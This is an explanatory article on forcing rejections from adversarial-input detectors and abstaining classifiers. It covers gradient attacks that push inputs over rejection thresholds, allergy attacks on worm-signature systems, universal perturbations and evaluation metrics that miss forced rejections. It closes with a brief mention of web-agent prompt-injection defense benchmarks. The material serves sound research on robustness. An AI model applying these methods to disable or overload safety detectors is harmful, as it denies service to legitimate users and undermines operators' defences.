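# Denial-of-service attacks on adversarial input detectors and abstaining classifiers

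## What does it mean to deny service through a detector or an abstaining classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign as "stop" or "speed limit 60", or an email as spam or legitimate. Machine-learning classifiers learn the sorting rule from labelled examples, and an attacker can make nearly all of them handle an input wrongly by altering it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) mention in *Playing it Safe* that stickers on a physical stop sign can lead an object-detection program to report a speed-limit sign.

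Training a classifier to answer correctly on all such inputs has proved hard. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) noted in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the best models of the time struggled to get more than 67% of test images right under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Many designers therefore let the system give no answer when an input looks manipulated or the model's confidence is low. An attacker can exploit this by altering legitimate inputs until the system refuses them. In this kind of denial of service, the system keeps running, but people entitled to an answer do not get one.

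The definition includes a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An attacker who can replace the whole image can obtain any output, which reveals little about the model. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated distance measure. A common choice for images is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

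A system can refuse to classify an input in two ways. A detector flags inputs as probably manipulated, so that the system blocks them or sends them for review. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) built such a system in *When Not to Classify*, which first checks the input for anomalies and classifies it only if the check finds none. An abstaining classifier, also called a selective classifier or a classifier with a reject option, itself returns either a label or "no answer", written ⊥. Both designs have the same effect on someone waiting for a label, and "rejection" here means the output ⊥ from either.

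A car that reads traffic signs with a camera might use an abstaining classifier. When the classifier returns "speed limit 60", the car adjusts its speed. When it abstains, returning ⊥, the car alerts the driver and hands over control. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a handover, or a controlled stop, is much better than acting on a wrong label, and that the model does not need to know the right answer to avoid giving a wrong one. Miller and colleagues describe a vehicle that pulls over, stops and waits for instructions when it detects an attack. This seems right, but a refusal still does some harm, even if it does less than a crash. Chen and colleagues use almost the same example, a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, and count two harms from rejecting it: the loss of service and the work of the human who has to step in.

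### Setting the rejection threshold

Most of these systems give each input a score that rises as the input looks more suspicious or as the model's confidence falls, and they reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The designer usually sets the threshold according to the share of legitimate inputs that the owner will tolerate being rejected. To do this, the designer runs the system on validation data, which consists of unaltered legitimate inputs not used in training. With 10,000 validation images and a tolerance of 1%, the designer places the threshold so that the 100 highest-scoring images fall above it. A tolerance of 5% gives a lower, stricter threshold, with 500 images above it.

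A system's clean rejection rate is the share of unaltered legitimate inputs that it rejects. If the sign reader has a clean rejection rate of 1% and the car passes 300 signs on a trip, the driver can expect about three needless handovers. Fixing the rate in advance makes it possible to compare two defences fairly, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs of every kind.

The clean rejection rate cannot predict how often the system will reject inputs when an attacker is trying to cause rejections. The rate reflects only the inputs that already lie above the threshold. An attacker is interested in the other inputs and how far below the threshold they lie, which the procedure above does not measure.

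Laidlaw and Feizi analyse a simple defence that adds abstention to a classifier that always answers. The system abstains whenever an input's margin, its distance from the decision boundary where the label changes, is no larger than a chosen value γ\*. They prove that raising γ\* lowers an upper bound on how often an attacker can obtain a wrong label, but raises the error on unaltered inputs, where a rejection counts as an error.

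An attacker with a budget of ε can bring any input closer to the boundary by ε, and so can force a rejection on any input with a margin of γ\* + ε or less. The clean rejection rate includes only inputs with margins of γ\* or less, so it does not determine how many rejections the attacker can force. Suppose that γ\* is 0.01, ε is 0.03 and 1% of ordinary inputs have margins of 0.01 or less, which makes the clean rejection rate 1%. The attacker can force rejections on all of the other 99% if their margins are between 0.01 and 0.04, but on none of them if their margins are above 0.04.

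Real models can have a low rejection rate on clean inputs and a high one under attack. Chen and colleagues examined CCAT, a training method that Stutz and colleagues published in 2020. It teaches a model to have low confidence on altered inputs, so that a confidence threshold will reject them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the CCAT model rejected 1.82% of the clean test images. It also did well on the usual measure of robustness, which does not penalize a model for rejecting an altered image. It scored 75.50% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. Yet Chen and colleagues report that for 99.30% of the test images, the model would reject some version in which no pixel changed by more than 0.02. This is one method on one easy dataset, and the figure comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

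The field's scoring rules had helped to hide the problem. Laidlaw and Feizi penalise a model for abstaining on an unaltered input, but explicitly not for abstaining on an adversarial example. They saw that a model could exploit this exemption by abstaining on everything, and relied on the penalty for clean inputs to prevent it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a public contest in telling birds from bicycles, with similar rules. Entrants could abstain on all adversarial inputs by any mechanism, but had to reach 80% accuracy on clean images, which was meant to rule out models that abstain on everything.

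That safeguard works against the lazy solution it targets, but not against a model that labels every clean photograph correctly and abstains whenever someone changes a few pixels. Such a model would meet the accuracy requirement and never make a confident mistake on an altered image, but anyone able to alter the images could stop it from working. Chen and colleagues list several other studies that do not penalize rejecting an altered input, and they make this omission their main complaint. To measure this vulnerability, an evaluation needs something like the maximum rejection rate, the share of inputs for which some change within the perturbation budget leads to rejection.

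### Two things an attacker may want

An attacker can seek two different results from a system that can reject inputs. One is an accepted error, where the system accepts an input but gives it the wrong label. For example, a self-driving car reads an altered "speed limit 60" sign as "speed limit 120" and accelerates. The other is a forced rejection, where the attacker makes the system reject an input it would otherwise have accepted and classified correctly. The car then returns ⊥ instead of reading the sign, and the driver has to take over.

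*Hack The Box* (2021) describes two attacks on a monitor, a type of detector that records how a network's internal values cluster for each class in training and rejects inputs that do not fit. An attacker can slightly change an input that the monitor would reject so that the monitor accepts it, or slightly change a valid input so that the monitor rejects it. The paper's example of the second attack is a face-recognition system that denies service to a legitimate user.

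An attacker who wants an accepted error has to change the label while keeping the input's score below the rejection threshold. An attacker who wants to force a rejection only has to push the score above the threshold, whatever label the classifier would have given. This does not prove that forced rejection is always easier, since a system may have large margins everywhere. But a designer who responds to accepted errors by making the threshold stricter also reduces how far an attacker has to move an input to get it rejected. In the margin example, raising γ\* leaves less room for wrong labels but enlarges the set of inputs that an attacker can push into rejection.

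The definition covers only legitimate inputs. If a filter blocks a spammer's disguised advertisement, the defence has worked as intended and this does not count as denial of service. Rejecting an input that the system would have rejected without interference does not count either, because the attack has not changed the outcome.

### Who gains from a refusal

The easiest motive to find is commercial. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an unscrupulous merchant who wants an intrusion filter to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. The merchant wants false alarms on the competitor's customers and has no use for a false "safe" verdict. A grudge against one person could also be a motive, as with the face-recognition user. A vandal needs no particular victim, because a few marks on a road sign could trigger a handover in every passing car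 that uses the same sign reader.

Other attackers want to overload the people who review flagged inputs. Suppose a website receives 100,000 legitimate images a day and its detector sends 1% of them, or 1,000, to human reviewers. An attacker who submits another 5,000 harmless-looking images a day, each altered so that the detector flags it, raises the reviewers' workload to 6,000 images a day. Because the altered images look normal, reviewers take longer to clear them than they would to dismiss obvious junk. Honest users whose images were flagged by mistake have to wait behind the attacker's images.

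An attacker may also force rejections in the hope that the owner will switch the defence off. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an adversary could degrade an intrusion detector so badly that administrators would have to disable it. In their example, the detector starts to reject many legitimate web connections. Once it is disabled, the attacker can carry out the intrusion it would have caught. In practice, owners may more often relax the threshold to stop the complaints, which makes accepted errors easier to cause.

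But forcing a rejection often gains the attacker nothing. Miller and colleagues distinguish two ways an altered image can reach a classifier. The attacker may pick an image from a private collection, alter it and submit it, or may intercept an honest sender's image and alter it before it reaches the classifier. Miller and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a correct answer is of no use when only the attacker will receive it. The same reasoning applies to refusals. Someone who alters their own photograph until a website rejects it has harmed only their own request, unless the purpose was to flood the reviewers or wear down confidence in the system.

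So the threat depends on whether the attacker can alter inputs that other people rely on. Miller and colleagues expected their two-step design to be practical for a service with both honest users and attackers if its false detection rate was low enough. This holds when attackers alter only their own submissions, because honest users then face only the clean rejection rate, but not when an attacker can alter an honest user's input before it arrives. Someone who modifies a road sign can do this, and Miller and colleagues class that person as a human "man in the middle".

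A carefully computed alteration is mainly useful to attackers who need to stay hidden or who can make only small changes. Other attackers could paint over the sign or delete an intercepted image, if that is just as easy and safe. A road crew will replace a sign covered in paint, but an altered sign that looks normal to drivers may stay up for months while the cars keep handing over control, and the owner may blame the software.

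Two other kinds of attack are also called "denial of service". Resource-exhaustion attacks use up computing time. For instance, an attacker can send a spam filter so many emails with images that its slow image analysis delays the mail. Forced rejection, by contrast, only requires the classifier to return ⊥ after its normal computation. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a case in which attackers sent a spam filter emails full of ordinary words so that it would later block legitimate mail. Forced rejection changes only the input and leaves the trained model as it is.

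### The precedent in network security

The idea of making a defence block the traffic it is meant to protect predates research on adversarial images. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems partly by the kind of harm they cause. An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as normal. They originally defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 they had tied availability more closely to false positives, in which the system filters out benign input as hostile. Accepted errors closely resemble the results of integrity attacks, and forced rejections those of availability attacks, although the resemblance is weaker for a sign reader, where a wrong label need not involve any hostile traffic.

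*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) gave a practical demonstration of denial of service in the same year as the first taxonomy. It studied systems that defend networks against worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. Worms spread too fast for people to respond, so these systems watch traffic, pick out suspicious packets and extract a pattern the packets share (a "signature"). They pass the signature to a filter at the edge of the network, which drops everything that matches. In an allergy attack, the attacker induces the system to produce a signature that matches normal traffic.

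Chung and Mok carried out the attack on a system called Autograph in two stages. Machines under their control first imitated infected ones by making connection requests that were bound to fail, until Autograph classed them as scanners looking for victims. The same machines then repeatedly sent fragments of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph turned the repeated fragments in traffic from suspicious machines into signatures, which would make the filter block real visitors who requested that page.

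The tests covered requests for three pages on a university website. Chung and Mok first loaded Autograph's list of forbidden signatures with pieces of those requests, which made the attack harder. They got around the list by sending random fragments that straddled the listed pieces. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum, at least 80% of rounds produced a signature that would block the target. The experiment used recorded traffic without the background noise of a live network, and the signatures mostly matched requests from one web browser. The attack worked on Autograph under those conditions. For other systems, Chung and Mok mainly analyzed the published algorithms.

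Chung and Mok argued that comparing each new signature with a store of normal traffic, and discarding any that would block it, deals with false alarms that arise naturally but not with those an attacker produces on purpose. They described a variant aimed at pages that do not exist yet, such as tomorrow's article on a news site that puts the date in its web addresses. A signature for that address matches nothing in today's traffic, so it passes the check and then blocks the page on the day it appears. The clean rejection rate has the same limitation, because it is measured on ordinary data and does not show how the defence treats data that an attacker has chosen.

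The method of attack differs, however, because Autograph keeps learning from the traffic it monitors, and Chung and Mok's attack changes what it learns. In the 2010 taxonomy, the allergy attack is therefore "causative", meaning that it influences training. "Exploratory" attacks leave the trained system alone and exploit the mistakes it already makes. Forced rejection through an altered input is an exploratory availability attack, a category that was almost empty for learning components in 2010. Barreno and colleagues wrote that such attacks were "not common" and suspected that an attacker without control over training had better ways to deny service. They gave only hypothetical cases, such as sending intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer so that an intrusion-prevention system blocks that computer.

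Their explanation was sensible for a web server in 2010, which an attacker could flood with traffic. It is less convincing for image classifiers, because work published from 2013 onwards showed how small a change can alter a neural network's output. An attacker who can make only small changes to a sign or a photograph cannot flood the system, but may be able to push the input over a rejection threshold.

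## How does an attacker make a model reject an input?

Most of these systems reject an input when a score passes a threshold, so the attacker tries to raise that score. Let x be the original input, δ the change, and r the rejection score. The attacker searches for the δ that makes r(x + δ) as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than the perturbation budget ε or moving it outside the valid brightness range. The attack succeeds if r(x + δ) exceeds the threshold.

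An ordinary attack on a classifier has the same form, but it maximises the classifier's loss, which measures how badly the output fits the true label. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) explains that an attack on a detector follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the gradient of the loss.

An attack that maximises the loss is poorly suited to forcing rejections. It first lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, but if the perturbation budget is large enough, it then raises confidence in a wrong label until a system with a confidence threshold accepts the input again. An attacker who wants a rejection has to keep the model's confidence in every label below the threshold.

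### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the best δ for a neural network. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, note that finding adversarial examples for neural networks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Attackers therefore use approximate searches. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows when the goal is rejection:

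1. Choose a random change within the budget and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the rejection score, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step, η, in the direction that raises the score.
4. Wherever a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
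5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with P(δ + η · sign(∇r(x + δ))), where P is the projection. Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 0.500, the budget is 0.020 and the step is 0.010. A random start might put the pixel at 0.513. If brightening it raises the score, the step takes it to 0.523 and the projection brings it back to 0.520. The other pixels have also moved by the next round, so the gradient at this pixel may have reversed. If it has, the pixel drops to 0.510.

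The fast gradient sign method is a version that needs less computation because it takes only one step of size ε. It finds the best change when the score is a linear function of the pixels, but its change can be far from the best when the score is nonlinear, as in a neural network.

PGD can also get stuck at a change that no small step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere in the budget. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by running 200 rounds from the unaltered image and from five random starting points, and by repeating the search with three step sizes. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. They counted an attack as successful if any run found a version that the model rejected. If every run failed, such a version might still exist.

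### What the attacker maximises

An attacker uses the same search procedure against almost every system, but the quantity to maximise depends on the system's rule for rejecting inputs. *HALO* (2025) makes this point about out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data.

The most common rule rejects an input if the highest probability the classifier gives any label is too low. Chen and colleagues attack this rule by minimising the logarithm of that probability, a method they call the Low-Confidence Inner Attack (LCIA). The maximum has no well-defined gradient where two labels tie, and the attack often pushes inputs towards such ties. They therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, (1/τ) log Σ exp(τsᵢ), where the sᵢ are the network's raw label scores and τ is 100. This stays close to the largest score but changes gradually as one label overtakes another.

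*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes an "inlier attack" in which a small change to a stop sign makes a detector reject it as unfamiliar, so the car does not respond to the sign. Against detectors based on confidence, the attack pushes the model's output towards equal probabilities for all labels, which would be 0.1 each with ten labels. The attacker does not need to go that far if the threshold is 0.9, because two labels at 0.5 each already lead to rejection. LCIA mainly raises the closest rival to the predicted label, while the equal-probability target also raises labels that have almost no probability. In theory, this makes LCIA the more direct attack on a high threshold.

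Some classifiers have an explicit abstain class. A model that classifies ten digits then has eleven outputs, and the eleventh means "no answer". The attacker maximises that output's log-probability. This is an ordinary targeted attack, like one that makes the model classify a 3 as an 8, except that the target is the abstain class.

A separate detector has its own score, which an attacker can raise directly. Kato and colleagues describe a system as two functions, one that chooses the label and one that decides whether to reject. An attack on the second function need not affect the first, so the classifier could still give the right label, but nobody would receive it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) requires attacks on detectors of manipulated text to leave the classifier's label correct, so that a human moderator who checks the flag finds a correct label and loses trust in the detector.

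Other systems combine confidence with a learned correction. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) multiply the model's confidence by the output of a small auxiliary network. They train this network so that the product estimates the probability the model gives to the true label, which is unknown when the system is in use. The system rejects inputs with a low product. Chen and colleagues attack it by minimising the sum of the logarithms of the two factors, so the attacker can lower the product by reducing either one. If the confidence is 0.95 and the auxiliary output is 0.90, the product is about 0.86. Reducing the auxiliary output to 0.50 lowers the product to about 0.48, even if the label and the confidence do not change.

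Another kind of rule measures how far an input's features, the values that the network computes internally on the way to its answer, are from those of known data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the training data vary little. The detector that Chen, Li and colleagues attacked computes a score of this kind at several layers and combines the scores into a single probability that the input is familiar. Their attack uses PGD to lower that probability. The attacker still changes only pixels, but uses the gradient to find pixel changes that will move the features away from the training data. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, likewise found that small pixel changes could make detectors based on either confidence or Mahalanobis scores treat familiar images as unfamiliar,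 and unfamiliar images as familiar.

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes a related defence that takes features from three layers and gives each label a score that falls as the features move away from that label's training examples. If no score exceeds a threshold θ, the system rejects the input. The paper notes that this is equivalent to adding a reject class whose score is always θ. Since the attacker cannot raise that score, the only way to force a rejection is to push every other label's score down to θ or below, which an attacker would do by minimising the highest one. The paper's own attack instead tries to get a wrong label accepted, by lowering the true label's score and raising the strongest rival's.

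### Attacking a check for disagreement

Chen and colleagues' defence checks whether the model gives the same label to very similar inputs. For an input z, it runs a short PGD search for a nearby point, T(z), where the model gives as little probability as possible to the label it predicted for z. If the label at T(z) is different, the system rejects z. The search may change each pixel by up to 0.0055 over 10 steps on CIFAR-10, and by up to 0.1 over 20 steps on MNIST.

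To force a rejection, the attacker has to find an altered input z for which the labels at z and T(z) differ. PGD can't search for this directly because it works by gradually increasing a quantity, and whether the labels differ is a yes-or-no condition. Chen and colleagues tried three substitute quantities. They call the resulting attacks "inner" because each searches within a chosen fraction of the full budget, whereas their "outer" attacks use the whole budget to look for misclassified inputs that the model accepts.

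The simplest inner attack is again LCIA, which minimises the model's confidence at z and ignores T(z). This works because the defence itself searches near z for a point where the model is even less confident in the label it gave z. If the model is barely confident in that label at z, the search will probably find a point that the model labels differently.

The Consistent-Low-Confidence Inner Attack (CLCIA) minimises the confidence at both z and T(z). It takes the logarithm of the highest probability at each point and minimises their sum, using the same smooth approximation as LCIA.

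The Prediction-Disagreement Inner Attack (PDIA) directly targets the disagreement between the model's predictions at z and T(z). For every possible label j, including the correct one, it searches for the z that maximises log pⱼ(z) − log pⱼ(T(z)), where pⱼ is the probability of label j. This difference is large when j is much more probable at z than at T(z). For example, if "cat" has a probability of 0.6 at z and 0.2 at T(z), the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. The attack then keeps the z with the largest difference across all labels.

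CLCIA and PDIA both depend on how T(z) changes with z. T is computed through 10 or 20 rounds of stepping and projecting, so it has no simple formula, and it is not differentiable. Chen and colleagues therefore use a "straight-through" estimate. They compute T(z) exactly when evaluating the objective, but when computing the gradient they assume that T(z) changes exactly as z does. This assumption is reasonable if T(z) stays close to z.

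These two attacks take a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, each of the attacker's 200 rounds has to repeat the defence's 10-step search. PDIA does this for ten labels, so attacking one image from one starting point with one step size takes 20,000 defence steps. LCIA avoids these steps because it never computes T(z) during the attack.

Chen and colleagues compared the three attacks on two versions of the defence, built on models they had trained with two standard methods, AT and TRADES. The table gives the percentage of test images that survived. An image survived if the search found no version of it within the full budget that the system rejected or accepted with a wrong label. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The outer attacks were the same in every column, so the differences between columns come from the inner attacks.

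| Dataset and base model | LCIA | CLCIA | PDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN, AT | 42.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

LCIA was the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and it also requires the least computation. The MNIST results were less consistent. PDIA was the weakest attack on one model but almost completely defeated the other. Testing the first MNIST model with PDIA alone would have suggested that about two thirds of the images were safe, but CLCIA could defeat all but 12.3% of them. The strongest attack would also have been hard to predict from theory. The straight-through estimate should be least accurate on MNIST, where T(z) can be furthest from z, yet CLCIA, which depends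 on that estimate, beat LCIA on both MNIST models.

### Why a rejection usually comes before a wrong label

When the confidence threshold is at least 1/2, an attacker provably never needs a larger change to force a rejection than to cause an accepted error. The proof assumes that each label's probability varies continuously with the input, and that the system accepts an input only if the highest probability exceeds the threshold.

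Suppose the system accepts x with label A and accepts an altered version, x + δ, with label B. At x, the probability of A is above the threshold t. At x + δ, the probability of B is above t, so the probability of A is below 1 − t, which is at most t because t is at least 1/2. The probability of A changes continuously along the straight line from x to x + δ, so it must equal t at some point on the line. At that point the other labels share the remaining 1 − t, so no label's probability exceeds t and the system rejects the input.

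The rejected point has the form x + sδ, with s between 0 and 1, so no pixel changes more than it does in x + δ. Any budget that permits the accepted error therefore also permits the rejection. An attacker may, however, have enough budget to reach the rejection region but not enough to cross it.

The proof depends on the fact that two labels cannot both have a probability above 1/2. Pang and colleagues use the same fact to show that when a model's confidence is above 1/2, the probability it gives the true label is above 1/2 if its answer is right and below 1/2 if its answer is wrong.

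The width of the rejection region and how soon the attacker reaches it depend on training, and the proof does not establish either. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, plotted a model's confidence along a straight line from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 7. With ordinary adversarial training, which trains a model to label altered images correctly, confidence stayed high along the line. With their own method, CCAT, it fell quickly and stayed low until the image was close to the 7. They present this as an advantage because the model rejects the strange images in between. But it also means that an attacker starting from the 2 needs only a small change to make the model reject the image.

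The CCAT training rule shows how little an attacker may need to change an input. For an altered training image, the target output is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all labels. The correct label has a weight of (1 − d/ε)^ρ, where d is the largest change to any pixel, ε is the training budget and ρ is usually 10. With ten digits, a training budget of 0.3 and a change of 0.02, the weight is about 0.50 and the target confidence is about 0.55. A change of one fifteenth of the budget therefore lowers the target confidence by nearly half. CCAT applies this target only to the altered images that its own training attack finds, and a trained network will not match the target exactly. Even so, the rule helps explain why Chen and colleagues could make the CCAT model reject some version of almost every MNIST test image with changes of 0.02 or less.

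The proof can fail if the threshold is below 1/2, because two labels can then exceed it at once. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, the probabilities of A and B can go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 without the system rejecting anything. This can happen in practice because designers usually choose the threshold to get a certain rejection rate on clean inputs, not to keep it above 1/2. The proof can also fail for text, because replacing one word with another is a jump, and there may be no valid sentence between the two versions.

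The proof also fails for a separate detector, because the point where the detector starts to reject need not be related to the point where the label changes. For example, a sign reader's classifier might use the digits in the middle of the image, while its detector uses only the border. An attacker could then alter the digits until "60" becomes "120" without changing the detector's score. To force a rejection, the attacker would have to alter the border instead, which might take a larger or smaller change. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Their results show that a wrong label need not trigger a detector, though they did not measure forced rejections.

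An explicit abstain class offers no guarantee either, since the top score can pass from A to B while the abstain class scores well below both. The check for disagreement is more reliable because a straight line from an input labelled A to one labelled B has to cross a point where the label changes, and the defence should reject inputs close to that point. This holds with any number of labels and at any level of confidence, provided that the defence's search finds the disagreement.

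An attack can cause a rejection before it causes a wrong label, even when no proof guarantees that order. The scores that Sotgiu and colleagues use are not probabilities, so two labels could both score above θ, and their attack was trying to avoid rejection. Yet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rejection rate at first rose as they increased the attack's budget, because slightly altered images had features far from those of any training class. With larger budgets, the altered images resembled the wrong class and the system accepted them. Sotgiu and colleagues counted the early rejections as successes for the defence, which is fair if the attacker wanted a wrong label, but an attacker who wanted a rejection could have stopped at a smaller budget.

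### A linear example

The difference in effort is easy to calculate for a model with two labels and a linear score. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s. A positive score means label A, and a negative one means label B. The model converts the score into a probability for A with the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If an input has a score of 4, the model gives A a probability of about 0.98, which is above a threshold of 0.9.

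Suppose also that the absolute values of the weights add up to 20, and that the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. The best attack lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. Changing a feature with a weight of 3 or −3 reduces the score by 3ε, and all the changes together reduce it by 20ε. Kato and colleagues use this product, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, to calculate the worst case for linear models exactly, without PGD.

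A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a score of log 9, or about 2.2, so the system rejects inputs with scores between −2.2 and 2.2. To force a rejection, the attacker must lower the score from 4 to 2.2, which takes a change of 1.8/20, or about 0.09 per feature. To cause an accepted error, the attacker must lower it to −2.2, which takes a change of 6.2/20, or about 0.31 per feature. Without a reject option, the label would flip at a score of 0, after a change of 0.20 per feature.

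| Confidence threshold | Change needed to force a rejection | Change needed for an accepted wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| No reject option | – | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Adding the reject option increased the change needed to cause a wrong label by 0.11, but it also let the attacker cause a rejection with a change of only 0.09. A stricter threshold of 0.95 widens the gap between the changes needed for the two failures. In this model, any increase in the change needed for an accepted error reduces the change needed for a rejection by the same amount. The tradeoff is less exact in neural networks, but the example shows why a designer who considers only wrong labels will keep tightening the threshold.

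Making the model more confident makes it harder to force a rejection, but mostly by removing the reject option. If all the weights are ten times larger, the score is 40 and the absolute weights add up to 200. With the threshold still at 0.9, forcing a rejection now takes a change of about 0.19 and forcing an accepted error takes about 0.21, so the system abstains only in a thin strip around the point where the label flips. If the designer resets the threshold to restore the old rejection rate on clean inputs, the old distances return.

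### One change per input, or one change for all

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every input, so the attacker needs the input before the system processes it, enough time to run the search, and information about the model. Chen, Li and colleagues assume "white-box" access, meaning the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate gradients. With "black-box" access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Rusert assumes that these outputs include confidence scores as well as labels, so the attacker can try a change and see whether it moved the detector in the right direction. If the system returned only a label or ⊥, each query would reveal much less. The attacker could instead run PGD on a similar model and hope that the result transfers. Stutz and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between models, though the work they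 cite concerns wrong labels rather than rejections.

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many different inputs. To find one that forces rejections, an attacker would collect n typical inputs and search for a single δ that maximises the average of r(x₁ + δ), …, r(xₙ + δ), within the same budget as before. PGD can do this by averaging the gradients over all the inputs. Finding δ requires the sample and either the model or a good substitute for it. After that, the attacker only needs a way to add δ to incoming inputs. For example, someone with brief access to a car's camera might leave a faint pattern on the lens without knowing which road signs the car would later pass.

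This is more convenient for the attacker, but the same change has to work on many inputs. In the linear example, lowering the score by 2 moves an input from 4 to 2, and a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects it. The same change moves an input with label B from −4 to −6, which makes the model more confident. In a two-label linear model, then, a universal perturbation that pushes inputs of one label towards rejection also pushes inputs of the other label away from it.

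A separate linear detector has no such protection. Its score rises in the same direction for every input, so a single universal perturbation works as well as one designed for each input, except at pixels already at the edge of the valid range. In a neural network the best direction varies between inputs, and experiments are needed to measure how much less effective a universal perturbation would be than a separate search for each input.

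## How is the attacker's maximum rejection measured?

Researchers often judge a system that can reject inputs by its robust error with detection. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defined this measure and used it to relate the two tasks in the title. An input adds to the error if the system misclassifies or rejects it unaltered, or if some altered version within the perturbation budget gets accepted with a wrong label. In symbols, the error is

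E[ max 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

Here x is the original input, y is its true label and f(x) is the system's output. The maximum is over every version x′ within distance ε of x. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all inputs.

As in the scoring rules described earlier, rejecting a clean input counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one carries no penalty. A system that labels every clean input correctly and rejects every altered one therefore gets a perfect score.

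Suppose a camera attaches a digital signature to each photograph, and a sign reader returns ⊥ whenever the pixels do not match the signature. If the sign reader labels all untouched photographs correctly, its robust error with detection is zero at any budget. But an attacker who can alter photographs in transit can get one rejected by changing a single pixel by one brightness step.

### Counting a rejection as a success

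In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) tested faster versions of Sotgiu and colleagues' layer-based defence. They set the threshold to reject 10% of unaltered images, and counted an altered image as correctly classified if the system labelled it correctly or rejected it. As in Sotgiu and colleagues' own tests, small changes led to many rejections, so all the detectors' accuracy rose. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that a weak attack improves the system.

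Crecchi and colleagues also plotted the rejection rates, so a reader can subtract the rejection rate from the accuracy to find what share of the images still got the right label. For example, an accuracy of 95% with a rejection rate of 60% would mean that only 35% of the images got the right label. But these rejection rates do not measure how many rejections an attacker could force. The attack tried to raise the score of a wrong label and left the reject class out of its objective, so each rejection was a failed attempt to get a wrong label accepted.

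Work on breaking detectors has used the same convention. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports "SR@N", the share of attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label and the detector does not flag the image. A score of 94% could therefore mean that 94% of the images got the chosen label and none were flagged, or that all of them got it and 6% were flagged.

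Some evaluations leave out forced rejections. *MEAD* (2022) tests each image against many attacks and credits the detector only if it catches all the successful ones, which is a demanding test for missed attacks. However, it includes an altered image only if the image fools the classifier, and it counts false positives only on natural images. If the detector flags an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly, the image appears in neither count, although the sender has lost a correct answer.

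*Feature Squeezing* (2017) does count such images, as "failed adversarial examples", but treats flagging them as useful because it gives early warning of an attack. The paper counts only alarms on unaltered images as false positives, and sets its threshold so that no more than 5% of those images exceed it. But if the attacker altered someone else's image, flagging it harms that person.

Recent tests of defences for web agents (AI programs that operate websites for a user) also measure false alarms when no attacker is trying to cause them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) ran each defence 60 times per agent on ordinary pages, half of which had a cookie banner. None of the detectors raised an alarm, but another defence, DeAction, raised one in 43 of the 60 runs with one of the two agents.

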